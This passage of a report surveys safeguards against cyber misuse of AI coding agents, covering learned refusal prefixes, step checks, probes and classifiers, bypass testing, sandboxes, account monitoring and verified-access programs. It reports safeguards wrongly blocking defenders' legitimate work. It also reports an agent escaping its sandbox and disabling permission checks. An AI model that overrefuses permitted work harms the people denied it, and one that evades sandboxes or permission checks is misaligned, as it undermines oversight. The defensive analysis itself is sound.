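Refusal training stays with the model in any scaffold. Extra training by Zhang and colleagues, for example, made three small models refuse far more often. Hahm and colleagues' defence, Prefix Injection Guard, leaves the model unchanged and controls how each reply begins.

In earlier tests, forcing replies to open with "I can't" restored many of the refusals that agent training had removed. But it also cut Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on ordinary tasks, from 22% to 10% for web tasks and from 84% to 47% for coding tasks.

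Prefix Injection Guard searches for an opening that does less damage. In each round, a language model proposes five openings, and the system tries each one on a small set of harmful and permitted tasks. Every opening *p* receives a score:

score(*p*) = share of harmful tasks refused + share of permitted tasks not refused

An opening that made the agent refuse everything or nothing would score 1, and a perfect opening would score 2. If the best score is high enough, the leading candidates guide the next round of proposals. After 20 rounds, the best of the 100 candidates becomes the start of every reply. In one published example, the opening commits the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones.

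The method raised refusals by an average of 66 percentage points in web agents and 45 points in coding agents. It produced more refusals than a safety-focused system prompt or a set of worked examples. Success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points.

Hahm and colleagues compared it with two general moderation models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, which screen for harmful content separately from the agent.

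| Harmful coding tasks refused | Llama 3.1 8B agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 only | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| WildGuard only | 12.2% | 26.9% |
| Learned prefix only | 35.6% | 69.5% |
| Learned prefix and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% |

The moderation models missed most of the harmful coding tasks, so a separate detector does not necessarily work well. The learned prefix did better, but with it the Llama agent still failed to refuse almost two thirds of the tasks. Adding WildGuard helped both agents without reducing their success on ordinary tasks any further.

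Those ordinary tasks tested general web and coding ability, so the results show that the agents remained useful, but not that they could tell an authorized penetration test from an attack.

The researchers could not set the start of a reply in the commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, so they added the learned text to the end of the user's prompt. This worked well in Gemini. In the Llama web agent, however, the refusal rate was only 14% with the text at the end of the prompt, compared with 79% with the text at the start of the reply. A company that runs a model can put the text at the start of the reply, but a developer who builds on someone else's model may have to put it at the end of the prompt.

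### Checks before each action

A refusal normally depends on the information the model has at the start. A step check examines each action before the agent carries it out, when the details are clearer. In the server example, the original request might mention only "our machines", but the scan command must include an address, which the check can compare with the project's files.

Xu and colleagues found that step checks worked better than refusal of the initial request. This may be partly because step checks have several chances to catch a harmful project. If a project has five revealing steps and a check has an independent 50% chance of recognizing each one, the check would catch the project about 97% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a purpose that is hard to see in one step is often hard to see in the next. This may be why a non-trivial share of the harmful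 cases still got through.

Repeated checks also increase the chance of stopping an honest user by mistake. If a check wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless steps, it would interrupt about 39% of harmless 100-step tasks.

Xu and colleagues got part of the same benefit with fewer resources by having the model predict its actions and their consequences before it started. But a correct prediction may not be enough, since Mythos 5 attacked in AISI's replay even though it could recognize the harm when asked. So the scaffold itself should stop the run if the predicted actions or consequences are harmful.

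Predictions can also be wrong. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents CAPER, which runs each command in an isolated, disposable container and observes the effects. If CAPER blocks the command, it undoes the changes. The container has no network access, so this method should be better at revealing damage to local files than effects on somebody else's server. *Shall We Approve?* reports that CAPER reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends combining it with a sandbox and human review for high-stakes actions.

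Claude Code already has a form of step checking. Its default permission mode, auto mode, uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls, while separate probes inspect the results of earlier calls for hidden instructions. Anthropic presents the combination as protection against prompt injection, since an attacker would have to get past both. A user who intends misuse doesn't need to hide instructions in a file, so only the classifier is likely to matter much against them.

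### A probe and a trained classifier

The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 work in two stages. In the first, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations as it processes each conversation. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. Both results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

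Anthropic does not give error rates for the separate stages, but an invented example shows why two stages can be better than one. Suppose the probe sends 99% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones to the classifier, which then blocks 98% of the harmful conversations it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they would block 97% of all harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. Blocking everything the probe flags would stop slightly more harmful conversations, but also ten times as many harmless ones. The classifier would also process only a small part of the traffic, which should make the system cheaper to run.

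Reading activations is particularly useful in agents because a detector can pick up signs of harm even when the model does not act on them. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the activations of models with tools still reflect much of the harm in requests the models accept. Hahm and colleagues similarly found that, in agents that failed to refuse harmful web tasks, a probe gave high scores to the explicitly harmful words.

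But a detector also has to recognize harm as it appears in an agent. Pan and colleagues found that structured tool descriptions weakened the signal that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat. A probe trained only on chat would therefore probably be less accurate in an agent.

To train its classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited cyber conversations and added simulated attempts to get around the safeguards. It then repeatedly added attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

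In Anthropic's own coverage test, the Fable 5.1 classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples, which spanned the categories the company's policy requires them to block. A near-perfect score can confirm that the classifiers recognize known kinds of misuse, but the test cannot measure further improvement. It is also weak evidence of how well the classifiers resist people who deliberately try to get past them.

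#### Fallback to an older model

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers it instead on most interfaces, as it did for Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that releasing Fable 5.1 gave attackers no additional cyber capability.

The fallback keeps the stronger model's abilities away from an attacker, but the attacker may still get useful work out of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can refuse, but its safeguards are weaker. In an automated test described by SC Media, attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% of the time against Fable 5.

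### Robustness tests

Anthropic and outside testers have tried to get past the classifiers on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Test | Model | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal bypass, two that worked only on specific tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% of attacks succeeded |
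| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal bypass and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponize |
| Gray Swan, vulnerable code | Fable 5.1 | 24 scenarios | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan, questions in chat | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

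A universal bypass works across many different tasks. It is much more dangerous than a bypass for a single task because an attacker who finds one can reuse it. Participants in the bug bounty found none in 1,000 hours of testing. That is substantial evidence, but six people working full time could do that much testing in a month. A well-funded group could do far more, and it would have no reason to report what it found.

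The number of hours is more informative than the number of attempts, because many attempts may be minor variations on the same idea. For the same reason, two successes in 100,000 attempts do not mean that each new attempt has a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding.

The automated test was harsher in some ways, since the attacker could keep trying and could tell when the safeguards had blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, less than a tenth of the rate against Opus 4.8. According to SC Media, Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber use, and said it had not seen a successful bypass of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

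For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from this test, added seven, and ran the new version eight times per model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on the new version. Because the tasks changed, the earlier 5.4% does not apply to Fable 5.1.

Trajectory Labs initially reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic decided that its policy permitted the output in one of them. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit. Testers got a working exploit in the remaining four sessions, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps, so these sessions were neither clear failures of Fable 5.1 nor complete successes for the safeguards.

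Some of the perfect scores come from small tests. Finding no successful attacks in 24 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 12%. For none in 100 harmful questions, the limit is about 3%. Both calculations treat the tests as random samples, and an attacker who chose tasks that suited a particular bypass could succeed more often.

To compare bypasses, Anthropic rates their severity by four criteria:

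- how much the bypass adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A critical bypass would score highly on all of these and affect a very capable model. By September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of one in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but it expects some less severe bypasses to exist. It describes breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber bypasses of Fable 5.

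A public dispute over Fable 5 shows why it matters that safeguards are separate from the model. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed the model, Anthropic replied that overcoming its refusals did not disable the separate safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. The company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the distinction is sound, because a screenshot of a model agreeing to a harmful request does not show that the finished product would help carry it out.

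The classifiers differ between models. On requests to find flaws in compiled programs, Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some cases that Fable 5.1's were designed to catch. A company can also tighten the safeguards on the same product. Anthropic added a classifier when it redeployed Fable 5, and it flagged a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests.

### Limits on execution and human approval

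A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. If it blocks network access, the agent in our example cannot scan the server. But the agent can still write a scanning script, and the user can copy the script to another computer and run it there. A sandbox therefore removes much of the danger that an agent adds to a chatbot, but not the danger that a chatbot already poses by writing harmful code.

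The limits can be narrower than a general sandbox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests a method called CODE-KIT, which restricts an agent's tools to what the current task requires. For instance, an agent asked to correct one file might get a tool that can edit only that file. The method was effective in tests of code generation, file management and system interaction. It is harder to apply to long, open-ended tasks, such as building a prototype, because nobody knows at the start which actions the agent will need. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* suggests that tools for these tasks would have to limit whole sequences of steps.

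An agent may also try to get around its limits. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In very rare cases during internal use, the model also started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Permission settings offer little protection if the agent can change them, so the operating system or another component outside the agent should enforce them.

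*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues that most developers asked to approve every command will eventually choose "allow all" or look for a way to avoid the prompts. This claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but it is plausible for an agent that runs hundreds of harmless commands a day. Asking only about unusual or irreversible actions would give people more reason to read each prompt, but it would still do little to stop users who are themselves misusing the agent.

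### Detection across sessions and accounts

Some misuse is hard to recognize in a single conversation. One of the groups in Anthropic's September report used an agent that delegated work to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Pogorelec (2026) uses this case in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* to explain the limits of screening each request separately.

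Monitoring across sessions can also reveal that one account has made hundreds of similar attempts, which is a good reason to investigate. Anthropic gives repeated attempts as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across multiple requests.

To make such monitoring possible, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5. This included business customers who had previously used its models under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of their conversations. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found the new policy difficult to accept.

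The company's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, it works in three steps:

1. The customer stores conversations in its own cloud account and can protect them with its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the development of cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials.
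3. The system sends any warning to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do.

The warning is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Security staff can load it into the software they already use to monitor their networks. According to Pogorelec, employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

This arrangement is well suited to catching a malicious employee, a stolen account or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. The company has the records and authority to find out whether a penetration test was real, which a classifier cannot do. The safeguard is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. Keeping each customer's records separate may also make it harder to notice the same pattern across unrelated customers.

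Anthropic gives no detection rate for the system. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new safeguards were ready. The company says effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so those customers' traffic probably had much weaker protection against misuse spread over several sessions.

OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and produces a narrowly defined safety signal while keeping zero data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

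Monitoring can still detect an attack too late, as it did for some of GTG-1002's victims, because a monitor that relies on patterns can't detect anything until there is enough activity to form a pattern.

### Which safeguards survive a change of setting?

Moving from chat to a terminal agent affects each safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | Effect of moving from chat to an agent | Misuse it can miss |
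|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Usually weaker, by very different amounts | Requests whose purpose the model overlooks or does not act on |
| Instructions in the scaffold | Change with the scaffold | Misuse by models that do not follow them |
| Step checks | Become possible, because there are actions to check | Harm that no single step reveals |
| Separate classifier | Keeps running, but needs training on agent tasks | Misuse unlike its training examples |
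| Execution limits | Become useful, because the agent can act | Harmful text and code that the user runs elsewhere |
| Account monitoring | Keeps running if the provider or customer stores the data | Harm done before a pattern appears |

The classifier and account monitoring depend least on the setting. Fable 5.1's probe screens all traffic, so a user cannot avoid it just by switching from chat to an agent or developer tool. Classifiers may also work when the model's own restraint fails, as Anthropic concluded about the incidents in its security exercises.

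Weaker refusals can still cause harm even with a strong classifier. Suppose a model accepts 5% of harmful requests in chat and 10% in a terminal, and a classifier independently misses 3% in either setting. Out of 100,000 harmful requests in each setting, the classifier would reduce the number that get through from 5,000 to 150 in chat and from 10,000 to 300 in the terminal, so the terminal would still let through twice as many.

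The result would be different if both safeguards failed on the same requests. If the model accepted every request that the classifier missed, 3,000 would get through in either setting, so the change in the model's refusals would make no difference. But the second safeguard would add far less protection than the separate error rates suggest. Such overlap is likely for requests that hide their purpose, because the model and the classifier have to infer that purpose from much of the same text.

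Anthropic's September results cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because the company ran its Claude Code test without the classifiers and measured the classifiers on other examples. To measure how much the two safeguards overlap, Anthropic could repeat the 61 malicious requests with the classifiers on and report which requests got past each safeguard.

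## What do safeguards cost legitimate developers?

Cyber safeguards have blocked a developer securing their own product and a company investigating a live attack. Anthropic's newer classifiers block less harmless work than its earlier ones, and several providers now loosen their safeguards for security workers who verify their identity. How much harm the remaining blocks do depends on how rare misuse is and on what a blocked developer or attacker can use instead.

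### Blocks on harmless work

Anthropic compared its models' safeguards using a general mixture of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model judged whether each session was purely defensive, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws or responding to an incident. Fable 5's safeguards blocked the most of these defensive coding tasks. Fable 5.1's blocked significantly fewer, and Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's blocked fewer still.

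The two Fable models block more partly by design, because Anthropic gave them a wider safety margin to match their greater capability.

Real traffic is a better test than invented requests, but this sample probably understates how much the safeguards hinder legitimate developers. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already had cyber safeguards, and some people whose work those safeguards kept blocking may have left before Anthropic took its sample. The sample also excludes penetration testers, because their work is not purely defensive. And if the grading model wrongly flagged the same legitimate sessions as the classifiers do, it would have removed those errors from the sample.

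Anthropic separately tested searching source code for vulnerabilities, a task that Fable 5.1 permits and defenders do routinely. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these searches than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5 did at launch.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's classifiers block relatively little defensive coding, but that the model itself refuses permitted requests in Claude Code more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. In the September test, Sonnet 5 failed to help in about 19 of the 610 runs with permitted requests. Each request ran ten times, so two requests that it nearly always refused could account for all 19.

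Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of X-Force Offensive Research at IBM, as saying that the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". These complaints predate the changes in Fable 5.1 and come from people whose work made them likely to be blocked, so they can't show how often ordinary developers are blocked.

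AppSec Santa (2026) describes another blocked defender, who asked Claude Code to explain how a malicious package's install script stole login tokens. Claude Code returned a policy-violation notice with a link to Anthropic's verification program. Anthropic lists studying malware as a benign use, but the defender was asking for the details of a working theft, and someone who wanted to copy the technique could have asked the same question.

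### Two blocked investigations

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November 19, gives a developer's account of a block in Claude Code. The author, a senior product engineer, asked for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and the engineer agreed to the change. Then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished with open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which proved that the flaw was real, helped to fix it and checked the repair.

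Anthropic's classifiers are meant to let users repair a known flaw, so blocking a repair would be a mistake. But proving that the flaw is real can require a working exploit, which Anthropic deliberately blocks for ordinary Fable users. The post does not show which request triggered the block or, as Cornelißen points out, which Claude model the engineer was using.

When an exploit for software the engineer uses becomes public, they want to know whether somebody could adapt it to attack their services. Claude has blocked that check too. A defender needs the answer to decide how urgent the repair is, but an attacker could use the same answer immediately.

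Safeguards caused Hugging Face a more urgent problem in July, when it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents and did not yet know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

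Hugging Face did not name the models that failed. Fortune (2026) describes an unnamed model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Claude Fable. If the models were Claude, the block was an error by Anthropic's own standards, which list log analysis and incident response as benign uses.

Even so, Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to find a capable model they can run themselves and vet it before they need it. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials inside the company, which would be a good reason to prepare one even if hosted models blocked no requests. But Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to switch during an attack, and many small companies don't have them.

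### Why most flagged sessions can be legitimate

A classifier can be accurate and still flag far more honest users than attackers, because attackers are rare. To use invented numbers, if 1 in 1,000 security sessions were malicious, a classifier that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about 21 honest sessions for every malicious one.

Out of a million sessions, 1,000 are malicious and the classifier flags 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 legitimate sessions, or 19,980. The malicious share of all flagged sessions is therefore:

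950 / (950 + 19,980) = 4.5%

Only about 1 flagged session in 22 is malicious. The table shows what changes if the false positive rate falls to 0.2%.

| Invented results for a million sessions | 2% false positives | 0.2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate sessions flagged | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Malicious share of flagged sessions | 4.5%, or 1 in 22 | 32%, or about 1 in 3 |
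| Chance of at least one false flag in 20 legitimate sessions | 33% | 4% |

Catching more attackers would hardly improve the first result. At a 2% false positive rate, only 1 in 21 flagged sessions would be malicious even if the classifier caught every malicious session.

If each false flag takes up half an hour of a developer's time, developers lose about ten and a half hours for every malicious session the classifier catches. At 0.2%, they lose about one hour. Losing ten hours is worthwhile if it prevents a serious break-in, but hard to justify if it only withholds something the attacker could easily find elsewhere. The last row of the table applies the same risk of a false flag to every legitimate session, but people who handle exploit code and attack logs will be blocked much more often than other developers. They may also be blocked when a half-hour delay matters most.

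A provider can lower the false positive rate by flagging only the most suspicious sessions, but the classifier will then usually miss more attackers. If lowering the rate to 0.2% also cut detection from 95% to 80%, the classifier would miss 200 malicious sessions instead of 50. Better training can avoid some of this trade-off. Fable 5.1's classifiers block less harmless work than Fable 5's but still flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test.

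The provider can also apply different rules to users who pass identity checks. Suppose that only 1 in 100,000 of these users' sessions is malicious. The original classifier would then flag about 2,100 legitimate sessions for each malicious one, so applying the ordinary rules to this group would make little sense.

### Verified access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run programs of this kind. OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak.

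Google's equivalent is Fairwind. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes it as a package that combines Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, with CodeMender, a scaffold for finding, verifying and fixing vulnerabilities.

| Program and tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
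| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing and exploit development, including with specialized models |
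| Google, Fairwind | Organizations | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Gemini's security model |

The checks become stricter as the access becomes more dangerous. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs professional evidence, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

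OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an organization's security history and record of ethical operations. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had not published selection criteria when it announced an earlier security model in July 2026.

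Some safeguards still apply after approval. Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in all three tiers. It warns approved users that its classifiers may block permitted work. By default, its program covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug bounty research, so a security firm needs separate approval to use it for client work. OpenAI also keeps some blocks even for Red users.

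Daybreak is off by default. In Codex, an approved user can turn it on for a security task and keep the standard safeguards for other work. This is a sensible design for a developer tool because the same person may work on an ordinary website and a penetration test on the same day.

The providers also monitor approved users. Anthropic generally requires data retention, while Google requires organizations to track which employees have access and how they use it. OpenAI's most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, works only from network addresses the customer has registered. Customers who use it with zero data retention must also set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

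### Objections to verified access

#### People the programs leave out

Google's program is not open to individuals, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's offer them only the lowest tier. Anthropic's Defense Access is explicitly open to open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers, but it does not cover exploit development. OpenAI's Blue tier does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so an individual who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model.

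Small testing firms without industry accreditation can still qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, recent evidence of client work and at least two testers with security certifications. A consultant who works alone cannot meet the last requirement.

Students have the least evidence to offer when they seek verification. Anthropic counts education and certification as benign uses, so most students should not need it. Those who want to practise writing exploits do, but they have no employer to vouch for them and no professional record.

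Anthropic responds that everyday secure development does not require the program. That is true only if the classifiers reliably let such work through, and techtipsy's engineer disputes that they do. Applicants also have to wait. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though Red Team applications currently take longer. Even two days is too long in the middle of an attack, so organizations that expect to need access are better off applying in advance.

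#### Stolen accounts

A verified account is more valuable to steal than an ordinary one because the thief also gets its looser safeguards. This is a real risk, as several of the groups in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys.

Both companies have tightened their account rules. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, GTG-50029 could have used stolen keys for a month only by repeatedly finding new ones. OpenAI's hardware keys prevent a thief from signing in with a stolen password alone. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls a computer where the user is already signed in.

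#### Privacy

techtipsy's engineer objected to handing over a passport and to letting Anthropic keep data about their product. Cornelißen also considers retention a sensitive issue, because the stored conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a company's own software. A leak could give attackers a list of weaknesses.

Providers keep records to catch misuse spread over many sessions, but Anthropic offers alternatives for organizations that can't accept this. Organizations already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work, and others may be able to store the records in their own cloud once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available. These options do little for individual developers, who have to accept data retention or give up access.

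#### Dependence on a vendor's judgement

A provider can refuse or withdraw access that somebody's work depends on. Anthropic reserves the right to do so at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

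Providers have reasons for some of this secrecy, since explaining a failed check in detail could help an impostor pass it next time. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. But in each case the company that made the decision also handles the complaint. An independent appeal would help most where the provider has made a factual mistake, because a reviewer could correct it without publishing how the checks work.

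### Do open-weight models make blocking pointless?

techtipsy's engineer and Hugging Face both switched to an open-weight model after running into a block, and an attacker can do the same. The engineer concludes that safeguards obstruct honest users while criminals use something else.

There is good evidence for the premise. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 is also highly capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public,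 did so in 56.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to weak safeguards. However, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

But the best hosted models have since moved well ahead. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs on the same benchmark, more than four times as many as GLM-5.3. An attacker who can't use Mythos 5.1 therefore can't get equivalent help by downloading GLM-5.3.

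A temporary lead can also be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders about five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months is a short time to fix flaws and update software that millions of people use, but defenders would have had no head start if attackers had received the model on the same day.

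Evidence on which models attackers prefer is mixed. The groups in Anthropic's September report chose Claude despite the risk of detection, and some stole keys to use it, so they must have thought it offered something the alternatives did not. But Anthropic cannot see the attackers who used other models, and Cornelißen cites the FBI as saying attackers prefer models without such safeguards.

The engineer compares Claude to a knife, which shops sell without an application form even though it can hurt people. But the two differ in scale. The activist in Anthropic's report used an agent against 42 targets, and one person could not attack dozens of organizations in a month with a knife.

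Open-weight models also make blocks less disruptive for defenders. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the security company's own benchmark when the models received only a prompt. If an open-weight model can do a task as well as a hosted one, a block does little to stop an attacker, and a prepared defender loses mainly the time needed to switch. A block hinders both much more when only the hosted model can do the task. The case for blocking is therefore much stronger for difficult exploits than for reading logs or making one-line fixes.
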